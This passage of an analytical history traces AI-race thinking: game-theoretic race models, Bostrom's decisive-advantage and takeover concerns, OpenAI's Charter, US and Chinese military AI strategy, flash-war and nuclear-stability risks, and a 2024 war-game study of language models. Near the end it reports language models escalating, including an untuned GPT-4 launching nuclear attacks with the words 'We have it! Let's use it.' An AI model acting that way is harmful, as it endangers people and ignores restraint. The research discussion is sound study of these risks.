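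Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A loser may have run dangerous tests during the race, as real laboratories do. If winner and loser contribute equally to the overall risk, enmity is 1, and neither knows its own capability, each can end up taking half the precautions it would take if only the winner could cause a disaster, because part of the benefit of being careful goes to the rival.

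The 2013 teams also choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two companies change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is neither very low nor very high, there are two equilibria. Either both companies race at full speed, or both slow down until safety research catches up, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. According to a summary of this work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make the slower pace harder to sustain. A company that can't see whether its rival is holding back has little reason to hold back itself. This is almost the reverse of the 2013 finding, in which ignorance looks safest when everybody chooses once and simultaneously.

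*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models safety differently from the 2013 model, in which safety only slows a team down. In the newer model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and each has to decide whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Higher enmity never makes this race safer either, which makes the result about enmity the most dependable of the 2013 findings.

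The gap between the competitors has a less predictable effect. When enmity is high and the trailing state already has a usable system, it may deploy that system while barely understanding it, because it has no better chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can compete less recklessly. When enmity is only moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to win even by gambling, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Hatz's summary of the model, that competition is especially dangerous between close competitors, therefore describes only the second case.

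Hatz's other point, that spending on safety can raise the total risk, also has limits. It applies only when states have been avoiding the most powerful version of a weapon and a small improvement in safety tempts them to use it. If they would have deployed that version anyway, extra safety reliably helps. This supports making large improvements in safety, or not publicizing small ones for a while, but it doesn't prove that safety research usually does harm.

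The 2013 model leaves out the possibility that some developers might also face a regulator. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of teams that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out the team's gains. In each round, there is also some chance that somebody discovers the unsafe work and the team earns nothing for that round.

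When the prize is large and close, the need for regulation depends on how much speed a team gains by being unsafe and how likely a setback is. Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. If the probability of a setback is below 33%, all teams do better on average when everyone takes the risk, because the extra speed more than makes up for the setbacks. If it is above 78%, teams learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe teams keep winning and the others copy them. Han and colleagues concluded that regulating unsafe work helps only in this middle zone. The zone grows with the number of teams, because it is more likely that at least one is reckless and beats the rest. This supports the 2013 finding about rivals, as does a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,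 2026), in which an industry split among more competitors puts more of its resources into speed.

The 33% threshold is sensible for a race to launch a product, where a failed team loses its investment, but much less so for superhuman AI. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the competitors' own gains. They also tried setbacks that spread to other competitors, but left out the effects on people outside the race. It would be strange for a regulator to ignore a one-in-three chance of a disaster that could kill bystanders.

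The results also change when the prize is far away, because teams then depend on what they earn each round, and safe teams do well. Expectations can therefore make a race worse. If developers come to believe that the prize is only a few years off, they have more reason to cut corners on safety, even if they are wrong.

Regulators usually don't know which zone they are in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed that teams promise each other to work safely and accept being slowed down as punishment if they break the promise. Teams that make no promise can take whatever risks they like. In their simulations, this produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone did, without discouraging risks that were worth taking. The promises work only if somebody can detect and punish a breach.

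All of these results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main predictions failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe moves about as often as those with a maximum of 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their moves.

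Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the statistical support for this was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. Because they found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them. If the patterns hold up, evidence that the other side is being careful may reduce risk-taking in a race more than warnings about the size of the danger.

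### Bostrom and the decisive lead

Bostrom took the argument to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a short account of the 2013 model. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. He asked whether the first project to build it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

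Bostrom's answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead and how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He found that in earlier races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the transition to superintelligence takes a week, a project that is six months ahead will finish it before anybody else has started. If it takes thirty years, the others have time to copy the leader, hire away its staff or form an alliance against it. Bostrom expected the transition to be fast, mainly because an AI that is good at research could work on improving itself.

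One objection is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom replied that an AI might not share people's reasons for holding back. Governments dislike risking everything, they disagree internally, and their soldiers and voters may refuse to go along. His reply is reasonable if the AI itself is in charge. If the AI obeys a government or a company, the people giving the orders still have most of those reasons, though they may no longer need many soldiers to go along.

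In the 2013 model, the possibility of a decisive lead makes the race so dangerous. A team's enmity is low if it expects to do reasonably well in second place, but close to 1 if it expects the winner to rule the world and doesn't trust the winner. So persuading governments or companies that the winner takes everything may also make them race faster. Bostrom pointed out that a project can be in a race even if it has no competitors, as long as it thinks it has some. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared Germany would get one first, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

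Bostrom wanted the competitors to collaborate, preferably early, before anyone knows who will be ahead. He also proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and that companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Both ideas are meant to reduce enmity by making defeat more bearable. But a promise to share the gains helps only to the extent that rivals believe the winner will keep it, and a winner with a decisive advantage could break it without fear of punishment.

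The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave a much shorter version of the argument in a 2016 TED talk. He imagined a machine as clever as a team of good researchers but a million times faster, so that it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. A six-month lead over the competition would then be like a lead of 500,000 years. Harris asked what the Russian or Chinese government would do if it heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy such a machine, and thought that even a rumour could make people "go berserk".

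Harris's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that research is all thinking. A biologist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for cells to grow, and an engineer still has to build the factory. A six-month lead could be very valuable without being worth half a million years. His point about rumours doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a government only has to believe that its rival is about to win. He proposed something like a Manhattan Project to find out how to avoid an arms race and make the AI safe, rather than to build it.

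### OpenAI enters the race

By 2015, people with the money to start an AI laboratory had read these arguments. Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in 2014, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in early 2015. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading laboratory trying to build superhuman AI, in 2014. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project of his own to build the AI, and that December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

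In the terms of the 2013 model, founding OpenAI added a team to the race. If two teams with an enmity of 1 are already racing and μ is 2, a third raises the risk of an accident from 0% to 33% with no information, from 33% to 50% with private information and from 42% to 53% with public information. The founders could have answered that the model leaves out their main worry. Its teams differ only in capability, so it makes no difference which of them wins. If one team would share its AI and another would use it to rule, it may be worth accepting a somewhat higher risk of an accident to improve the odds of a good winner. But every team can claim that it would be the good winner, and most of them probably believe it.

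The founders soon had this suspicion about each other. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over who would control a proposed for-profit version of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's aim was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They noted that Musk was afraid that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create such a dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to set up a company that let Musk do the same. Bostrom's concern about a decisive strategic advantage had become a practical question about who should control a company. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

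### The Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, brought together AI researchers, company heads and scholars at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Hassabis of DeepMind and Sutskever of OpenAI were among those who signed.

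One principle, on the race between developers, is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The final one repeats Bostrom's idea that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, and adds that it should not serve only one state or organisation. The participants thus distinguished the race in weapons from the race between developers, a distinction many later speakers did not make.

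90% of them could agree on the principles because none required a developer to slow down, let anybody inspect its work or tell its rivals how far it had got. A company could sign all 23 without changing anything it did. The teams in the 2013 model also want to avoid the race and would much prefer that everybody take precautions, but each still gains by taking slightly fewer than the others. The principles did make it normal for the heads of rival laboratories to say publicly that racing was dangerous, which may have made later cooperation a little easier.

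In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

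This specific promise closely follows the advice of 2013. If OpenAI kept it, one fewer team would be competing at the most dangerous moment, and the leader would no longer have to drop its precautions because a rival was right behind it. The promise is also unusually generous, because OpenAI offered to give up the race and asked for nothing in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a later model of how rivals might avoid a dangerous technology race, the side that is behind agrees to give up one kind of technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader.

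But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because safety work and policy advice alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore planned to race until near the end, then stop if a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival was ahead. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival fit that description, and a company that has spent years and a great deal of money trying to win has a strong incentive to decide that none does. It would also have to know how close its rivals were, which they might keep secret. Nobody outside OpenAI could punish it for breaking the promise, whereas the promises that Han and colleagues later modelled worked because a team that broke one lost speed. A rival that read the Charter in 2018 could therefore believe OpenAI was sincere and still not rely on the promise when deciding how fast to go.

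## 2014–2019: governments declare that they are competing

On 15 November 2014, eight months before AI researchers published their open letter, the US Defense Secretary, Chuck Hagel, told a defence forum in California that the Pentagon had to stay ahead of any potential adversary. The Foreign Policy Association reported that he had written in a memo to officials that "American dominance in key warfighting domains is eroding". His programme became known as the Third Offset Strategy. In his speech, which AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) quotes, he listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing as the technologies he wanted, but not AI.

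The strategy was the idea of his deputy, Robert Work, and it outlasted Hagel, whose resignation President Obama announced nine days later, according to CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014). An offset uses better technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an enemy's larger numbers. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work explained that the United States had offset the Soviet army with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Russia and China were now close to matching the United States in guided weapons. He thought AI and autonomy would supply the third offset.

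Work wanted machines that learn and react faster than people, computers that help commanders decide, soldiers' equipment such as head-up displays, crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together, and partly autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack. He said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but that a machine should be able to protect troops from attacks at machine speed, as Israel's Iron Dome does against rockets. The $12–15 billion he mentioned for 2017 was for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test these ideas. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported that by May 2016 he was defining the whole strategy by AI and autonomy. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven, which used AI to sort drone footage.

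Work assumed that a race in AI weapons was already under way. He quoted a Pentagon advisory board as saying, "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not". He cited China's heavy investment in robotics and a prediction by Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, that a fully robotic unit might soon conduct operations by itself. This evidence is fairly thin, since a general's prediction doesn't show that the weapon exists, although a defence official who waits until it does may respond ten years too late. Work also warned that the United States shouldn't count on a lasting advantage, because companies were driving AI and everybody would be able to buy it. He meant the programme to deter war, but a planner in Moscow or Beijing who read the speech had much the same reason to respond as the neighbour in the drone example, who sees 50 new drones and can't tell what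 they are for.

### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. The live video of the match was blocked in China at the last minute, according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. On 20 July the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Two professors who had advised it on AI told the *New York Times* that the match had been a sort of "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans into spending heavily on science.

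The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Quartz pointed out that the newspaper hadn't named the professors, who said only that the defeats had played a role. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, noted in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center, which cites Lee's book, begins the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion.

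The dates don't fit this version well. Ke Jie lost his last game on 27 May, and the government completed the plan on 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a strategy that covers farms, courts, hospitals, chips and defence. China had also published an earlier AI plan in May 2016, a year before the match. That plan, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was meant to carry out a 2015 programme that began before AlphaGo had beaten any champion.

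The 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate for the Sputnik moment, and the Council on Foreign Relations names it as such. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* quotes Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, calling the match a watershed because people all over China had watched it. By the time Ke Jie lost, the mood was calmer. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, one Go teacher said he had felt a sense of crisis in 2016 but now wondered how AI could help his pupils.

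Imitation explains China's AI plan at least as much as AlphaGo does. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, including a national research strategy. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) treats the Chinese plan that followed as a late industrialiser's attempt to catch up by copying. The Chinese government gave a similar reason, writing that the major developed countries were already making AI a national strategy. AlphaGo probably helped officials get money and attention for a policy they had already begun.

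Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts how, in 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen and others called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a Sputnik event, this time with the United States as the country in shock.

### The plan of July 2017

The plan sets targets for three dates. In the table, the "core" industry makes AI itself, and the related industries are the much larger group whose growth the government expected AI to drive.

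| By | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

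In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that China must seize the initiative and build a first-mover advantage. It thus declares fairly openly that China is competing with other countries for leadership in AI. Much of the rest of the document concerns civilian uses such as teaching, care for the elderly and traffic control, with companies choosing the technology and the state supplying guidance and some of the money.

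The State Council also planned for AI to support military command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. It wanted civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and civilian and military users to share technology with each other. American planners could reasonably worry about this, since a foreign observer can't easily tell which Chinese laboratories are working for the army. Foreign observers would have the same difficulty with American companies if the Pentagon bought its AI from Silicon Valley, as Hagel and Work both intended.

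The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. It promised to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", invited foreign companies to open research centres in China, and proposed international cooperation on problems such as the safety supervision of robots. It set numerical targets for industry but not for these promises.

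Axios reported on the plan under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), but the plan's passage on competition refers to "the world's major developed countries" and does not declare war. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so the government was partly trying to catch up with them. Ding went further and argued that people exaggerated China's strength in AI, Vanian (2019) reported in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

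China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI is also weak evidence about the third race, to build the first superhuman AI. A country can want to lead in AI for better factories and stronger armed forces, without believing that a superhuman machine is on the way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence.

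### Putin, Musk and the headlines

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin spoke to students in Yaroslavl about science and careers, in an event broadcast to schools across Russia. He called AI the future of humankind and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." This is probably one of the most quoted remarks about AI.

Putin also called a monopoly in AI "strongly undesirable" and said that Russia would share its know-how with other countries if it became the leader. AP's *Putin* (2017) reported both points the same day. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, complained that more excitable outlets had reported Putin as saying Russia would use AI to take over the world. Meyer thought Putin's worry about monopoly was similar to Nick Bostrom's worry about a decisive lead. But Meyer's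 own headline used the line about ruling the world, and WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opened with a joke about Putin giving students "tips on planetary domination".

The missing half makes Putin sound less like a conqueror, though not especially generous. He promised to share AI the way Russia shares nuclear technology, which mostly means selling power stations. Opposing a monopoly was also easy for Russia because it wasn't going to have one. In the same talk he predicted that wars would be fought by drones, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender, according to The Moscow Times. In his opening remarks, which don't mention AI, he had told the students to outdo their competitors abroad and added that he wasn't talking about enemies (Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017)). The event reads as a pep talk about national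 competitiveness with a military aside, and it included no programme or budget.

Elon Musk shared an article about the speech on 4 September and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." He had signed the company founders' letter on autonomous weapons two weeks earlier, but this warning was about states competing for leadership in AI. He didn't explain in that post how such competition would start a war. One possibility is that a state which expects its rival to gain a decisive lead attacks before that happens. Musk suggested another in a second post, that an AI itself might decide to strike first.

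"Most likely cause" is a ranking, so a person can think that AI competition is the most likely cause of a world war and still think that a world war is very unlikely. Reporters partly lost this distinction. Gajanan (2017), *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, kept the ranking in the headline, but the second sentence of the article said Musk had warned that AI "would be the likely cause of World War III". Coverage had moved from a talk to schoolchildren to a forecast of world war within four days, although no government had changed its policy in that time.

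### What the analysts recommended

In the same month as the Chinese plan, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at the Belfer Center, a study for the US intelligence services' research agency. They expected AI to matter as much for national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and examined how the United States had managed each.

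Allen and Chan concluded that states sometimes can't avoid an arms race but can manage it. They warned against relying on bans, citing the history of aircraft. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar craft, but in the First World War they bombed each other's cities. Allen and Chan thought armies would find AI as hard to resist as aircraft. Nuclear weapons were a more encouraging precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals by treaty while remaining enemies. But AI is harder to limit this way, because inspectors can't count copies of a program as they could missile silos. Allen and Chan wanted the United States to keep its lead, spend money on safety and study which uses of AI it should try to restrict by treaty. This was much less than the open letter's signatories had asked for, but more than most governments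 were doing.

In his essay *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that states would go well beyond research plans by protecting their national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers. He thought the resulting arms race, in the broad sense of a contest for leadership, might bring AGI sooner. His main example was DeepMind, which Britain had let Google buy, and he asked whether Britain should buy it back. He said that predicting nationalism did not mean approving of it, and he hoped that countries would eventually treat AI as a global public good. Still, a minister could follow the advice about champions and takeovers and ignore this hope, since a country can protect its own companies alone but needs every other country's cooperation to make AI a global public good.

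Lee's *AI Superpowers* came out a few months later. He argued that the big discoveries in AI had mostly been made and that the next stage, putting them to use, suited China, which had more data, tougher entrepreneurs and a helpful government. His firm invested in Chinese start-ups, so he had an interest in people believing this. He disliked race framing because a race has only one winner and both countries could gain from AI, and he worried more about mass unemployment than about war. Readers could easily miss these views because the book has "superpowers" in its title and describes a Sputnik moment near the beginning.

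### What Chinese officials said

In December 2016, before any of the announcements that made Western headlines, China submitted a position paper on autonomous weapons to the other CCW states. China doubted that existing law was adequate and worried that such weapons would make wars easier to start and therefore more frequent. It supported a binding agreement modelled on the ban on blinding lasers, Toby Walsh's favourite precedent. No other permanent member of the Security Council had gone that far.

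In April 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons very narrowly. A weapon counted only if it was lethal, ran its whole mission without human intervention, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any general would want a weapon like that, so China would have had to give up very little. The position let China side with the campaigners while its arms companies continued to develop autonomous weapons.

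Even so, some of the concern was probably real. Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 study, talked to Chinese officials and attended conferences in China during 2018. His *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reported that several officials were worried about an arms race in military AI. Some feared that drones would lead to accidental war, because states had no agreed rules for how to treat an attack on one. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said that China and other countries should cooperate to prevent the dangers of AI. An executive of the state arms company Norinco, by contrast, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and treated the change as inevitable.

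Allen judged that China's development and export of increasingly autonomous weapons contradicted its stated wish to avoid a race. He also found that Chinese organisations routinely translated and analysed American reports on AI. So people in Beijing were reading Work when he said that the competition had begun, much as Work had been reading Gerasimov. In September 2018 Xi sent a message to a conference in Shanghai supporting international cooperation on AI, and at the end of October he told the Communist Party's leadership that China had to be in the front rank. American politicians have also combined the two aims. In his farewell address in January 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Biden warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead.

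### The commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice-chairman. Other members included senior figures at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, companies that could expect to sell the government much of what the commission might recommend.

In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. They said little about whether there had to be a competition. They wanted the government to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and prepare the armed forces to use AI widely by 2025. By then, the ideas Work had proposed testing in 2015 had become the premise of a national strategy.

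The commissioners also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that armies could lawfully use properly tested weapons of this kind if a human commander authorised their use. They also said that nobody had a good definition of what to ban or a way to verify compliance, and that promises from Russia and China would probably be empty. China's 2018 definition of such weapons gave them some reason for suspicion. Noel Sharkey, who had warned of a robot arms race in 2008, told the BBC that the report was shocking and frightening.

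Despite their distrust, the commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans would ever order the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Nobody could verify that promise either. They presumably thought it worth having because the United States would give up nothing it wanted, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have meant giving up the Third Offset.

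## 2016–2026: warnings that machine speed could start a war

From about 2016, some analysts warned that military software could start a war by acting faster than people can follow. The best known was Paul Scharre, who had moved from the Pentagon to CNAS, a Washington think tank. He called the danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In 2021, the American commission on AI asked for a promise that only humans would order the use of nuclear weapons.

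### From the stock market to the battlefield

American market regulators traced the crash to a fund company that wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the share index. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. That raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In 14 seconds the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, after which buyers came back and prices began to rise.

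Each program did roughly what its owner had told it to do. The trouble came from the combination, which nobody had tested.

Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, and both require an officer to approve every response, which takes 30 seconds. Then one navy lets its software respond in one second. The other will lose any exchange in which it waits for an officer, so it delegates too, even if it trusts its software less. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for a podcast.

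One day a drone from the second navy drifts close to the first navy's ships, whose software jams it. The second navy's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and sends more drones forward before it loses contact with them. The first navy's software now detects a swarm approaching and fires. Both navies have tested their systems, but only against guesses about the other's software, because each keeps its code secret. By the time the admirals find out what is happening, a ship is on fire, and they have to decide within minutes whether the other side meant to attack.

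In a 2018 article for *Foreign Policy*, which CNAS (2018) also published, Scharre pointed out that regulators have installed circuit breakers to take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have none. An exchange can halt trading because everyone trades through it and accepts its rules, while two enemies have no such authority above them. The exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of the 2010 flash crash, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

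The comparison has limits. A program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, but a missile battery runs out of missiles, and ships take hours to arrive. Software might turn an encounter into a battle within a minute, but it would usually take a government to turn that battle into a war, and governments have sometimes chosen to treat a deadly clash as an accident. Cyberattacks fit the comparison better because they need no ammunition. Scharre still framed the idea as a question in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

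A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused the war. If people can be rushed into war like this, the ban sought by the open letter's signatories would not prevent it.

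No war or military crisis is publicly known to have begun or grown because autonomous systems reacted to each other. The known accidents are of another kind. In 2003, for example, American Patriot batteries, which identify targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. The victims were on the same side, so nobody retaliated. The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring, because two forces that both delegate such decisions to machines have rarely faced each other in a crisis. Investigators would also need both sides' records to prove that a case had occurred.

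### A reason to strike first

In the second of his 2017 posts about a third world war, Elon Musk imagined an AI that strikes first because it calculates that this is the most likely way to win. A government would first have to let an AI launch weapons without human approval. The closest known precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s, and by most accounts even that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

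Specialists worried more about what AI might lead people to do. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, held three workshops on the subject in May and June 2017. Its press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), called AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and said the hazard was that AI might encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks. Edward Geist, one of the two researchers who wrote up the workshops, had said in 2016 that it was too late to stop the arms race and had pointed to software that finds hidden missile launchers.

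Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, started from the fact that nuclear peace rests on retaliation. A state is safe from a surprise attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to hit back, so states hide them on submarines and move them around on trucks. If a country has 100 missiles on trucks and an enemy can find 50, the other 50 will destroy the enemy in return, but if the enemy can find 97, missile defences might stop the remaining three. In a crisis, the enemy may then be tempted to attack, and the other country has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. AI could bring this about just by sorting satellite images and other data faster than analysts can.

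A country that keeps its missiles on trucks doesn't know whether the enemy can find 50 of them or 97. Geist and Lohn therefore wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quoted their warning that even a modest improvement might undermine a state's sense of security. They also thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. One possible reason is that its owner could be tempted to gamble on it while the victim still had enough missiles for a nuclear war.

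Participants at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could ever do this. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate convincing fakes, thought states would learn to fool the trackers, since most machine learning is vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Officials and analysts at the last workshop suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications instead. That might well work, but an attack on satellites during a crisis could look like the opening of a nuclear war.

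States can also respond by building more weapons. In November 2015, Russian television showed a supposedly secret slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a huge warhead to the American coast after an American first strike. The drone needs some autonomy because radio works badly under water. Geist and Lohn saw it as a response to Russian fears about American targeting and missile defences. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and noted that a state can offset better tracking with a larger nuclear force. This is an arms race in the strict sense, and AI matters to it even though it doesn't fire the weapons.

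John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate submarines, which have been hard to find, could make a state less confident in its ability to retaliate.

AI might also make nuclear war less likely. Geist and Lohn thought that a proven AI adviser could reduce human error and the risk of miscalculation, though many experts at the workshops feared that an enemy would hack it or poison its training data. Most participants at the last workshop doubted that arms control for AI itself was feasible or desirable, but some at an earlier workshop noted that inspectors could monitor the sensors that a tracking system needs.

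### War games with language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it possible to ask an AI what it would do in a crisis, which nobody could do when RAND held its workshops. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each run, eight copies of the same model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn a country could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and send messages. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

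In the game, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models built up their armed forces in every scenario, even though disarmament was available and beneficial. Escalation sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues could not predict these jumps.

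The researchers called their work a proof of concept. The arms build-up is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had written rival ambitions into the countries' descriptions. They also noted that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

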